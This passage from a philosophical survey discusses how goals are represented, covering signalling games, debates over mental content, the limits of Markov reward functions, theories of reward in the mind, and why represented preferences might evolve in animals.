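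Start with one ball of each kind in every urn, so that the pair succeeds half of the time. Suppose that in the first round the state is A, the sender draws signal 1 and the receiver draws act A. The sender's urn for state A now has two balls for signal 1 and one for signal 2. The receiver's urn for signal 1 has two balls for act A and one for act B. The chance of success in state A is now

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{11}{18}$$

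or about 61%. In state B it has dropped to $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{12}$, about 42%. The average is just over 51%. The improvement is tiny, but it feeds on itself, because each success makes the same combination more likely.

Suppose that the pair settles on the first signalling system. Hearing signal 1 raises the probability of state A from ½ to 1. It also raises the probability of act A from ½ to 1. In information theory's units, the signal carries

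$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{state A}\mid 1)}{P(\text{state A})} = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{act A}\mid 1)}{P(\text{act A})} = \log_2 \frac{1}{1/2} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

about each. The payoffs don't favour either, since they depend only on whether the state and the act match. So "the state is A" and "do A" are equally good translations of signal 1.

Lewis suggested distinguishing indicative from imperative signals by who has to deliberate. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, builds this into the signalling game. In one state, the pair gets a payoff only if the sender deliberates and the receiver acts at once. In the other, they get it only if the receiver deliberates and the sender acts at once. The signal for the first state is imperative and the signal for the second is indicative. This fits some animal calls rather well. California ground squirrels have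 one alarm call for hawks and another for ground predators, but they sometimes use the "ground" call for a distant hawk and the "hawk" call for a ground predator that is already close. Huttegger suggests that the "hawk" call is an urgent instruction and the "ground" call is information to act on with more care.

Kevin Zollman objected that each of Huttegger's signals still carries perfect information about both the state and the act. In Zollman's own game, as Chen describes it, two receivers must do different things. For example, a lookout might signal to two hunters, Ann and Ben. If a deer comes from the left, Ann should chase it and Ben should block its path, and if it comes from the right they should swap. The lookout could give both hunters a high whistle for "left" and a low one for "right". The pitch alone then reveals where the deer is but not what the hearer will do, since Ann and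 Ben respond differently. Alternatively, the lookout could give the high whistle to whoever should chase and the low one to whoever should block. In that case, the pitch alone reveals what the hearer will do but not where the deer is.

This separates the readings only if we consider both hearers of the whistle. Ann knows that she is Ann, so if she hears the whistle for "chase", she could still work out that the deer is on the left.

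Chen's game comes closer to what Millikan has in mind. Each message has two parts, and the receiver can also observe something that the sender can't. In some of the stable outcomes, one part of the message stands for a fact, and the other indicates whether the receiver can determine the right act from that fact alone or must combine it with what they observe. About a third of the simulations that reached a fully successful outcome reached one of this kind.

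These imperatives are not yet goals, because "do A" specifies an act and a goal specifies an outcome. The reason A is worth doing appears only in the modeller's table of payoffs. Ward notes a related difference. Lewis and Huttegger call a signal imperative when the receiver simply carries it out, whereas Ward treats a fixed link between a state and one behaviour as a reason to deny that the state represents anything. The two views are compatible if a directive is always linked to the same outcome but can produce it through different movements.

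### Does a goal have to be inside?

All of this assumes that having a goal is a matter of what is inside the system. Daniel Dennett's work is the usual starting point for denying it. On an *instrumentalist* view, having a goal is being reliably predictable as if one had it. We treat the system as fairly rational, ask what it would do if it wanted such-and-such, and see whether the prediction works better than simpler ones. A *realist* holds that there must be an inner state which stands for the outcome and helps to cause the behaviour. They give different verdicts on some familiar cases:

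| System | Instrumentalist | Realist |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Marginal: "it wants 20 degrees" predicts nothing that its setting doesn't | Usually no, though the setting is a candidate |
| Bacterium | Yes, in a modest way | No state for food, at most one for "worse, turn" |
| Reinforcement learner with stored values | Yes, while the prediction works | No state for the outcome |
| Reinforcement learner that plans | Yes | Yes, if the outcomes it models guide its choice |

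Thermostats are a harder case for realists than they tend to admit. A thermostat's metal strip correlates with the present temperature, its dial correlates with the temperature the room ends up at, and the device runs the heating until the two match. Shea's chapter describes a mechanism of this form as one way for a system to have separate descriptive and directive states. Ward, however, denies that the arms of James Watt's steam-engine governor represent how far to open the valve, because they can move it in only one way. A thermostat that can only switch on a furnace should fail Ward's test for the same reason. But a building's control system that could reach the same setting by running a heater, opening a vent or lowering the blinds would seem to pass. This puts the boundary lower than most people would expect, though not absurdly low.

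The instrumentalist has to choose the bacterium's goal carefully. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* also gathers around some chemicals that it can't use as food. The instrumentalist can predict this behavior by assuming that the bacterium wants whatever its receptors respond to, but not by assuming that it wants food.

The disagreement is sharpest over two game-playing programs that make the same moves, one by planning and the other from a table of stored values. The instrumentalist holds that they have the same goals, while the realist thinks that only the planner represents its goal. An instrumentalist could reply that this difference has no consequences while the programs behave alike, and that once their behavior diverges, for example because a prize has become worthless, the predictions about them will diverge too. This reply is good as far as evidence goes, because we find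 out what a system represents by observing it in new situations. But the planner can cope with the worthless prize because it already had a state standing for the prize before anybody tested it, an explanation the realist view can accommodate.

Dennett allows that talk of inner representations can be useful. Raleigh discusses Dennett's example of a pocket calculator in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*. Even if the calculator's symbols mean something only because people use it to do sums, we may still need to say that one part subtracts and another carries the one to explain how it works.

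### Food, sugar or fitness?

Suppose an animal has a state that directs it towards ripe fruit. The state might stand for sugar, for food or for whatever increases fitness, because the animal's ancestors got all three by eating ripe fruit. Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with a frog that snaps at flies. The cells that trigger the snap respond to small dark moving things, which in a frog's normal surroundings are mostly flies and mostly food.

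Shea would settle the content by asking what caused the behaviour to persist. Flies helped the frog to survive because they were nutritious, not because they were black. This test also seems to rule out fitness as the content, since increased fitness is the fruit's effect on the animal and doesn't explain how the fruit produced that effect. The test is less useful for choosing between food and sugar. Shea concedes that it may be unclear whether the relevant cause is the fly as a biological kind or as a flying nutritious object. Karen Neander would assign a content nearer to the stimulus, on the grounds that a toad's cells don't respond to food that doesn't look right.

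One can also accept some indeterminacy. According to Raleigh, Papineau thinks the states of simple creatures may have no very exact content, and that finer distinctions arrive with more complex minds. This is plausible for goals. A frog may behave the same way whether it is after flies or food, but an animal that sometimes sought fruit for its sweetness and sometimes for its calories would have a use for distinguishing the two.

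A thought experiment by Paul Pietroski, retold by Raleigh, is more troubling. Creatures called kimus live near a hill, and predators called snorfs pass by each morning. A mutation gives one kimu a state that responds to red light and draws it towards red things. Every morning it climbs the reddened hilltop and so avoids the snorfs, and its descendants take over the population. If what a state represents depends only on how it benefited its users, this state is about snorfs, even if no kimu can recognise one.

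For goals, this result would erase the distinction between a behaviour's function and its goal. The function of the kimu's climb is to avoid snorfs, but if the kimu has any goal, it is to reach something red. The plankton that follow the light show the same gap. Ward's question is whether a state represents at all, but Ward's idea also suggests how to determine what it represents. If somebody moved the red light into the valley, the kimu would change its route to reach the light and walk straight down among the snorfs. What the state stands for should depend on which outcome it adjusts behaviour to reach, as well as on why selection kept it.

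### Is content only a gloss?

Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, argues that no theory of this kind can identify a single content without relying on the theorist's preferences. The frog's cells objectively correlate with flies, with food and with small dark moving things. An explanation that mentions food is more transparent if we have already decided to explain how frogs get nutrients, but that is a fact about us. Shea replies that the choice depends on causes, which would be the same whatever anyone wanted explained. Shea gives the example of longer texts, which tend to be harder to explain, even though the number of words determines a text's length and not how hard it is to explain.

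Egan also argues that content is not essential to explaining behaviour. Once we have explained how an internal structure correlates with things in the world and helps to produce behaviour, adding that it represents food is merely convenient. Shea answers that correlations can explain how an animal reliably produces an outcome but not why that outcome counts as a success. Rupert (2021), in a commentary also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, questions whether cognitive science needs to explain success at all. People who have just seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when listing furniture. Explaining this may well involve representations, but neither writing "lamp" nor leaving it out is a success or a failure.

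Rupert's point seems right about much of psychology, but it matters less here, because a goal is something one can fail to reach. Egan accepts that the internal structures are real and help to cause behaviour. A planner and a creature that acts from habit differ in such structures, so the distinction between them would still hold on Egan's view. The theorist's purposes would settle only whether to describe the planner's state as standing for food or for sugar.

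### Control without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin are *enactivists*, who explain cognition by an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. They think that basic minds have no representational content at all. In one of their examples, a creature chases and grasps a leaf swirling in the wind. Its biological history determines the target of this behaviour, but in their view nothing inside the creature is true or false of that target. They think content arises only with language and shared social norms. They use the term *hard problem of content* for the problem of explaining how content could arise any earlier from natural relations such as correlation. They also argue that a state's history can't help to cause what the creature does now.

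Raleigh points out that the same history fixes their targets. If the past can't give content a causal role, it can't give one to directedness at a target either, so the kimus are equally a problem for both views. Raleigh also makes a point about imagination that applies even more directly to goals. Hutto and Myin suggest that imaginings may not represent anything if they can't be accurate or inaccurate. But a desire is neither accurate nor inaccurate, and it clearly has content, because there is something that would fulfil it.

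*Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to answer the enactivists. Someone who grasps a moving leaf has to combine sight, touch and posture, and the movement that worked last time may not work now. A reinforcement learner that plans has a *forward model*, which predicts the state each possible action would lead to, so it can assess even actions it has never tried. These predictions differ from the signals of the frog's fly detector because no stimulus triggers them and they stand for states that haven't happened yet.

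This is a strong reply to the claim that control of action never needs content, but a weaker one in the case of the leaf. Rusanen and colleagues allow that a fly with few options may manage without representations, and a person's grasp could also rely more on stored responses than on planning. They also take the forward model to stand for the algorithm's own simplified environment, not for the physical world. The model could still represent a goal, but the goal may not be what an onlooker would suppose. Their claim that value estimates also represent goals is harder to accept, because a value estimate is a single number, and two quite different outcomes that are worth the same amount will have the same estimate.

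## What reward and value signals say about a goal

A reinforcement learner that looks up stored values has no state that stands for the outcome it gets, but its reward and its estimate of what an action is worth are both numbers it does have. Reinforcement learning researchers often treat the reward as the goal itself, so perhaps these numbers already represent a purpose.

### What a reward of 7 means

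*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. Suppose that a rat can take one thing from a maze and that water brings a reward of 7. If everything else brings 0, the rat should take the water, but if the food brings 10, it should leave the water. Doubling all the rewards would change none of its choices, so a reward of 7 for one rat could mean the same as a reward of 14 for another.

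Abel and Ho borrow from linguistics the distinction between syntax (the form of expressions and the rules for combining them) and semantics (what the expressions mean). They treat rewards as syntax. Rewards combine over time and across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, to form values, and the values rank policies. On this account, a reward function's meaning is the ranking of policies it produces, so two very different reward functions can mean the same thing.

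For example, someone training to run a marathon in under four hours might give herself a point each time she beats the previous day's speed. If slow days cost nothing, she can collect points for ever by alternating slow days with fast ones. Andrew Ng and others proved in 1999 that extra rewards are only sure to leave the best policy unchanged if they have the form

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

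where $\Phi$ gives every state a score, $s$ is the old state and $s'$ is the new one. With $\gamma = 1$, the runner loses a point for slipping back by as much as she had gained. Going up, down and up again then earns her one point, the same as going up once. She now has daily rewards as well as the distant one, but her best training plan is the one she had before.

On this account, what a reward means depends on the environment. If water and pellets always arrive together in a rat's cage, a reward for water and a reward for pellets rank the rat's policies identically, so they mean the same thing. But we would normally say that a rat seeking water and a rat seeking pellets have different goals, even if nobody has yet separated the water from the pellets.

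### Why goals combine and behaviours don't

Goals combine with knowledge. A runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching prevents it has a reason to stretch. Goals also combine with each other, and Abel and Ho point out that behaviours don't combine in the same way. A rat might face a big cheese, with a small blue cheese to one side of the path and a small pink one to the other. Its best path to the big cheese and the blue one bends towards the blue side, and its best path to the big cheese and the pink one bends towards the pink side. The average of these two paths goes straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. To get all three, the rat has to combine the goals first and then work out a path.

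Stored values have the same weakness as behaviours. Suppose a rat at a junction can turn left for 10 units of food, turn right for 10 units of water, or go straight on to a room with 8 units of each. In that room, it can take either the food or the water, but not both.

| | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Value if only food counts | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Value if only water counts | 0 | 8 | 10 |
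| Sum of these two values | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| True value if both count | 10 | 8 | 10 |

A rat that learned the first two rows separately and then added them would go straight on, which is the worst choice. Each stored 8 is correct only if the rat then takes one particular thing, and it can't take both. Adding the *rewards* for food and water and then recalculating would give the right answer, but recalculating requires either a model of the maze or a new round of learning.

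### A goal that single-step rewards can't express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis* that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward signal. If this is right, reward can express any goal.

A reward function can express the goal of following one particular policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that it can give +1 for the action the policy picks in each state and −1 for any other. Goals that several policies would satisfy equally well are harder to express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) treat a goal as a set of acceptable policies and ask whether some reward function would make all of them better than all the rest. They limit the question to *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current step, and prove that for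 some goals in some environments, no such reward function exists.

A small case is enough to show this. A system goes back and forth between two rooms, starting in room 1, whatever it does. In each room it can do $a$ or $b$, and the goal is to act differently in the two rooms. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards for actions in each room. Over one visit to each, a policy that does $x$ in room 1 and $y$ in room 2 earns

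$$V(x,y) = r_1(x) + \gamma\, r_2(y)$$

Later rounds repeat the first one at a discount, so they multiply every policy's total by the same factor and we can ignore them. Now add up the totals of the two good policies:

$$V(a,b) + V(b,a) = r_1(a) + r_1(b) + \gamma\,[\,r_2(a) + r_2(b)\,] = V(a,a) + V(b,b)$$

The rewards of the two bad policies add up to exactly the same total as those of the two good policies. No choice of rewards can therefore make both good policies beat both bad ones, because the good policies would then have the larger total. For instance, if we give 1 for $a$ in room 1 and 1 for $b$ in room 2, without discounting, the policy $(a,b)$ earns 2 and the bad policies earn 1 each, but $(b,a)$, which is just as good as $(a,b)$, earns 0.

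Goals that reward can't express aren't rare. Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction is acceptable. Abel and colleagues drew random goals for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the goals were inexpressible. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer goals reward could express. They also proved that a goal can be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward function expressing it in all of them. That makes it harder to tell the rat that is after water from the one that is after pellets by looking at how one reward function ranks policies across many environments.

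One way around the two-room result is to give the system 1 whenever its action differs from its previous action. Both good policies then earn full reward and both bad ones earn nothing, but whatever supplies the reward needs a record of the previous action. Another way is to use more than one signal, as *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) does. We could, for example, count the $a$'s and the $b$'s separately and require that neither count exceed one per round. Both methods use numbers to express the goal of acting differently, which a single number computed from the present step can't do.

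### Which goals fit

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a single-step reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They proved that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can capture the ordering if and only if it satisfies five axioms. The first four are the standard ones that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for rational choice:

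- **Completeness:** for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

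The fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*, is about time. Let $t$ be one step of experience, and let A and B be two ways that things might go afterwards. With $u$ for how good a history is, the axiom requires that

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

where $t \cdot A$ is the step followed by A, and $\gamma(t)$ is between 0 and 1. An opening step may therefore weaken a preference about what comes next, or remove it, but can't reverse it. The two-room goal needs a reversal. After $a$ in room 1, it is better to do $b$ in room 2, and after $b$ it is better to do $a$.

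If only the first four axioms hold, one can still define the reward for a step as the amount by which it improves the history so far. This preserves the reward hypothesis only in a weak form, because calculating the reward may require remembering everything that has happened.

Some ordinary goals break the axioms. Suppose chance gives you 0 or 1, and you then choose 0 or 1. If you care enough about a predictable total, you should choose the opposite of what chance gave you, which breaks the fifth axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises a problem for completeness. Some philosophers think happiness and justice can't be compared, and it is unclear how to measure a walk on the beach against breakfast. A reward function must assign a number to each, so it builds in a comparison that the person may not have made.

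Bowling and colleagues also distinguish two cases. The agent could calculate the reward from what it observes, or a designer could calculate it, perhaps from things the agent never observes, and give the agent only the number. In the second case, the reward signal can express the designer's goal perfectly even though nothing in the agent represents that goal.

### What reward signals do in a mind

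In a standard reinforcement learner, the same number trains the system and defines what counts as doing well. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) argues that it is hard to find anything in people that does both. A training signal should be simple enough for an inborn mechanism to produce, whereas what counts as doing well should be something a person could pursue for its own sake.

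*Nativists* think that inborn signals both train us and are what we aim at. Food, sex and bodily harm trigger reward or punishment from birth, and everything else gets its value by predicting them. This fits temporal-difference learning well, which needs a stable signal to learn from. It is much less convincing as an account of what people want. It makes science and love mere means to getting certain signals, and it implies that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces those signals directly (*wireheading*). Some people behave a little like this, as when they scroll compulsively on their phones, but they often regard it as a problem and can sometimes stop. A nativist could reply that the inborn signals only train us and are not what we aim at. That seems likely enough, but it doesn't explain what we do aim at.

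On the *goal-based* view, the goal comes first and reward is calculated from it. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, point out that nobody awards points to animals in the wild. The taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, and the animal has to work out what it is worth. They suggest that the brain represents both a current state and a desired state along several dimensions, including hunger and thirst but also things like money and professional status. If $\delta$ is the distance between the two states, then reward is the reduction in distance:

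$$R_{t+1} = \delta_t - \delta_{t+1}$$

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its straight-line distance from where it wants to be is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$ units. Drinking 4 units of water reduces the distance to 3, for a reward of 2. Drinking another 4 units overshoots and increases the distance back to 5, for a reward of −2. The reward for the same amount of water therefore depends on the animal's state.

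There is good evidence that people can create rewards from goals. Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, had people learn which of three keys to press for each of six images. In some blocks, correct presses earned a point. In others, each trial began with two unfamiliar abstract pictures, one labelled as the goal, and a correct press made the goal picture appear. People learned from the pictures, but not as well as from points, and they did worse as the number of different picture pairs in a block rose from one to four. In a second experiment, they learned better when they could identify all the goal pictures by one feature, such as colour, than when they had to consider shape, colour and fill together. Molinaro and Collins think keeping a goal in mind takes up working memory until people can reduce it to a simple rule.

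These experiments show that a goal can turn an arbitrary picture into a reward, but not where the goal came from. The participants took the pictures as goals because the experimenters told them to, and presumably they already wanted to do the task properly. De Font-Reaulx objects that acquiring a new goal is naturally a kind of learning, and learning needs a standard of success, which on this view only a goal can provide. An inborn setpoint for water would stop this regress for thirst, but it is harder to see what would stop it for someone who comes to want to be a lawyer. Juechems and Summerfield also accept that liking alone drives some behaviour, such as sneaking an extra bite of dessert when full.

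De Font-Reaulx's own proposal, *evidentialism*, is that reward signals are evidence about something else, called *basic value*, which the mind represents and tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx compares this to vision, where signals from the retina update our estimate of an object's distance, but the estimate is about the distance, not the retina. This would explain why someone can want a donut less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without tasting it again. It would also explain why we might refuse the button, since an artificial signal is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. The essay *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* makes a similar point about a dish made with insects. The writer feels disgust but knows that any insect in the mouth would cause it, so the disgust is only weak evidence that the dish is bad.

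It is hard to say what would make an estimate of basic value wrong. We can check our estimate of an object's distance by reaching for it, but there is no obvious equivalent for basic value. De Font-Reaulx answers that basic value is defined by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. Someone could be trying to maximise holiness even if there is no such thing. From this definition we can tell which internal states are the estimates, but I don't think we can tell what they estimate. According to de Font-Reaulx, learning will fail if the target is healthy eating and the signal tracks sugar. But unless something determines the target, we could just as well say that the target is sugar and learning has succeeded.

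Theories that derive a signal's content from its function might specify what reward and value signals represent, perhaps as whatever they evolved to track. But that could be something like reproductive success, which few people seem to be trying to maximise.

### Values in how a mind divides up possibilities

All three views locate what a mind values in its reward signals or its goals. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that this leaves out the *state space*. Before a system can assign a value to anything, it needs to divide the world and its own options into a manageable number of cases. Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself, "meat or dairy?" If she had asked "spicy or not?" instead,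 she might have eaten something else.

In some artificial systems, the state space reflects only the reward. An engineer who builds one robot to trim a maze's hedges and another to find the way out will have the first represent the hedges' height and the second a floor plan. Anyone who knew the robots' rewards and circumstances could work out which state space each one needs. Human state spaces have other sources. In one experiment, French speakers watching a video were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when somebody changed direction, which matches how the two languages describe motion. Old values can also shape a person's state space, as Masha's did. Aronowitz concludes that a person's state space partly constitutes what they value, so Masha is ambivalent and not merely slow to update her habits of thought.

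This seems right about where the information is, but it is less clear that Masha still values keeping the law. How a person divides up the options shows which differences they attend to, but not which side they favour. A butcher and a vegetarian both divide food into meat and everything else, yet they want opposite things. Aronowitz's case of Hamza shows why the division still matters. Hamza cares about birds and needs new windows. He compares single and double glazing, although he knows that a visible coating does far more to protect birds, so he ends up with windows that serve his goal badly.

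Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that goals themselves produce the divisions. They define a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Distributions that are equally preferred form a single *telic state*. If you only want to reach the park, all the routes there belong to the same state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass your favourite café belong to a different state from those that don't. This approach can represent the two-room goal because the preference applies to whole sequences, not single steps.

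The proposal explains how a goal could organise what a system represents, but it assumes that the system already represents the goal. Amir and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a rat that must visit several places in order, within time limits, to get food. They expect a learner with telic states to master this task faster, provided that it represents its own goal in enough detail. A system also can't keep only the distinctions that matter to its present goal. Someone who had lumped together all the routes to the park wouldn't know which one to take when they wanted coffee. They would need a more neutral record of the routes, and Amir and colleagues do assume a separate model of the environment. They cite findings that maps in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex change with an animal's goals, and that some prefrontal activity carries information about both location and value.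 Those findings fit their proposal, but they would also fit a brain that stores facts and values separately and combines them for the task at hand.

### What a stored value leaves out

Researchers have not settled whether brains store the values of actions. Some critics of this idea prefer models that adjust the policy directly, although Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that these models are not really free of value either.

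When a system stores values, they can represent how much reward to expect. The learner in the corridor, for example, eventually gives walking on a value of 9. It is reasonable to say that this 9 represents expected reward, because the learner uses it to choose and because it can be wrong, as it would be if somebody had locked the door. But the value would be 9 whether food, water or a mate was behind the door, so it ranks walking on above the crumb without specifying what walking on is for.

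That is why the habitual rat keeps pressing for spoiled pellets: nothing in its stored value for pressing ties that value to pellets.

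## Why natural selection would favour represented preferences

Stored values take little energy to maintain and use, and a rat that relies on them usually eats well enough. Representing goals takes more energy, so if some animals do it, it presumably benefited their ancestors. Philosophers of biology have mostly asked why beliefs evolved, and the main argument about why represented preferences evolved grew out of a dispute over whether the same answer applies to them.

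### From one cue to many

According to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's *environmental complexity thesis*, the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with complexity in its environment, meaning variation that matters to the organism. If one action were best in every situation, an animal would gain nothing by finding out which situation it was in. Kim Sterelny developed the idea in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). In *The Natural History of Desire* (2015), Spurrett accepts Sterelny's account of belief but not his account of desire.

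Sterelny starts with a *detection system*, which links one cue to one response. A cockroach runs when hairs at the rear of its body detect a gust of air. Such a system works well in a *transparent* environment, where simple cues reliably go with the things that matter, but badly where cues are ambiguous or other animals fake them. For example, predators lure some fireflies by copying the flashes the fireflies use to find mates.

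A detection system can become more elaborate in its inputs or its outputs. An animal can use many cues to track one thing. Reed warblers, for example, decide whether to throw out a possible cuckoo egg by its size, colour and shape, by when it appeared, and by whether they have seen a cuckoo nearby. An animal can also respond to the same information in several ways, so one that notices a predator may flee, approach it or stay alert. Sterelny calls a state with both features a *decoupled representation*. It tracks something in the world but does not have the function of producing any particular behaviour, and Sterelny counts it as belief-like. He predicts that selection will favour such states only where the benefit of better decisions outweighs the burden of the extra machinery.

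Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, give a condition of this kind a mathematical form. They compare a jellyfish that always swims hard, as a defence against predators, with one that swims hard only when it senses a predator. Let $R$ be the probability that the second jellyfish rests when no predator is near, and $M$ the probability that it rests when one is. If the unit is what a jellyfish would lose by resting through every encounter with a predator, and $\gamma$ is what it would save by resting at all other times, then sensing pays when

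$$\gamma R - M > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of the sensor. Suppose that $R$ is 0.7 and $M$ is 0.2. With $\gamma$ at 0.8, the left side is 0.36, and sensing pays unless the sensor is expensive. With $\gamma$ at 0.2, avoiding predators is nearly all that matters, and the left side is −0.06, so even a free sensor would do harm. But the same sensor with a more cautious threshold might give an $R$ of 0.3 and an $M$ of 0.03, which brings the left side back up to 0.03. Turner and colleagues conclude that complexity makes it easier for cognition to evolve, and that a fairly regular environment doesn't prevent it but does limit which decision rules can get started.

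Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, agrees that decoupling matters but doubts that a variety of responses is the right test. A vervet monkey that sees an eagle may hide, get ready to fight or only become more alert. It could have one representation of an eagle with three responses, or separate representations of a near eagle, a distant one and one in between, each with a single response. Papineau would instead call a representation decoupled if it leads to different behaviour when combined with different motives. An animal might see a fruit tree and lie in its shade when hot but climb it when hungry. Frogs seem to fail this test because they use different visual information for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping threats.

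If Papineau is right, any creature with beliefs must have motives for those beliefs to combine with, though the motives might be very simple.

### Sterelny's case for drives

Sterelny thinks that the argument for beliefs does not extend to desires, because an animal's internal environment is much less hostile than its external one. A predator can benefit from misleading its prey, but there is no such advantage in a kidney misleading the brain, since all the parts of an animal depend on the same offspring. Selection should therefore make the body's signals clearer and its receptors better at detecting them. A *drive* such as thirst is a signal that the body has departed from the state it needs to be in. Sterelny asks what an animal would gain by acting on a preference about drinks rather than on the sensation of thirst, if such signals are reliable. When two drives conflict, a built-in ranking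 can determine which one the animal acts on.

Sterelny uses "preference" to mean motivation that represents the external world and makes it possible to work out means to an end. He allows that preferences have advantages, because they let an animal act without an immediate good feeling, choose more efficiently among many behaviours and cope with needs its ancestors never had. But he thinks only hominids and perhaps a few other species have them.

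Papineau doubts that there is a sharp line here:

- Higher desires may still need feelings to move anybody. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, "Elliott", who had lost normal emotional reactions and could think about an everyday choice for half an hour without making it.
- Some drives have targets outside the body. The male sex drive surely aims at fertilisation, not just at a lower level of some hormone.
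- Many birds and mammals learn new wants. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value passing the landmark.
- Even simple animals can probably act on two motives at once, as long as the motives don't call for incompatible movements.

Papineau thinks humans can value more things than gulls because they can represent more things, rather than because they have a special kind of motivation. The point about learning seems the strongest. The point about sex is weaker because it relies on the drive's biological function to identify its goal, and the two can differ.

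### Spurrett's reply

Spurrett disputes Sterelny's assumptions that bodies signal their needs clearly and that clear signals are enough to determine what to do. He also disputes Sterelny's demanding standard for what counts as a preference.

A signal can be unclear even when no deceit is involved. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. The response of salt receptors depends partly on how much sodium is already in the body. Temperature signals come from separate receptors for warmth and cold, which are unevenly spread over the skin. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on the nose, and the lips have hardly any, so an animal has to combine many readings to find out whether it is cold. More accurate readings also require more resources. Spurrett (2018) adds in *The Descent of Preferences* that the inside of a body can be hostile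 too, since it can contain parasites and genes with conflicting interests. An animal may therefore need to track its own needs by many cues, just as a reed warbler uses many cues to detect cuckoo eggs.

Even if every signal were perfect, an animal would still have to choose what to do, just as chess players can see the whole board and still find it hard to choose a move. A cold animal could shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. Eating usually provides water as well as energy, and one feeding site may be richer but more dangerous than another. Animals also can't do everything at once. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, imagines an animal built like a Swiss Army knife, with a separate appendage for every activity. Real animals use the same limbs for different activities, so a dog can't walk and scratch at the same time.

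A fixed ranking of drives can handle some of these conflicts. Some sea slugs eat almost any animal matter, including eggs, but while laying they release a hormone that stops them from eating their own. The slug doesn't have to represent the eggs as worth sparing. But a strict ranking wastes opportunities. If thirst always takes priority over hunger, an animal will give up a large meal for a sip of water. To weigh one against the other, an animal needs a common scale. Spurrett argues that calories couldn't be that scale, because the scarce resource is sometimes energy and sometimes water or time.

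The dispute is partly about what counts as a preference. For Spurrett, a preference represents how much an outcome or action is worth, and an animal can have preferences without representing goals or planning. Spurrett offers model-free reinforcement learning as proof that preferences can be useful without belief-like states. This standard is easy to meet, since even a rat that presses a lever out of habit would have preferences.

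So far, the argument supports represented *value* but not represented goals. It goes further when an animal already has belief-like states. Such states can guide many different actions, so the animal needs a way to set priorities among those actions. If it can also simulate situations it isn't in, it can assign value to them, which makes planning possible. Spurrett thinks this valuation uses the same sensitivity to reward as ordinary experience, applied to outcomes the animal only represents.

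### The price of keeping rules

An illustration with invented numbers shows one way in which it could pay to attach worth to outcomes. Suppose that an animal can recognise 10 foods and has 4 needs, each at one of 3 levels. Its body can then be in $3^4 = 81$ states. If it meets two foods at a time, it could use any of these methods to choose between them:

| What the animal stores | Entries | Extra entries for an eleventh food |
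|---|---:|---:|
| A rule for every pair of foods in every state | 45 × 81 = 3,645 | 810 |
| A value for every food in every state | 10 × 81 = 810 | 81 |
| A value for every food at each level of each need, added up over needs | 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 | 12 |

The step from 3,645 entries to 810 doesn't depend on values, since a ranked list of the 10 foods in each state would also take 810 entries and would work equally well for simple choices. The second step does depend on values, because it involves addition and ranks can't be added. Suppose that seeds are worth 6 and berries 3 to a very hungry animal, while seeds are worth −2 and berries 4 to a very thirsty one. An animal that is both very hungry and very thirsty can add these values to get 4 for seeds and 7 for berries, even if it has never been in that state before.

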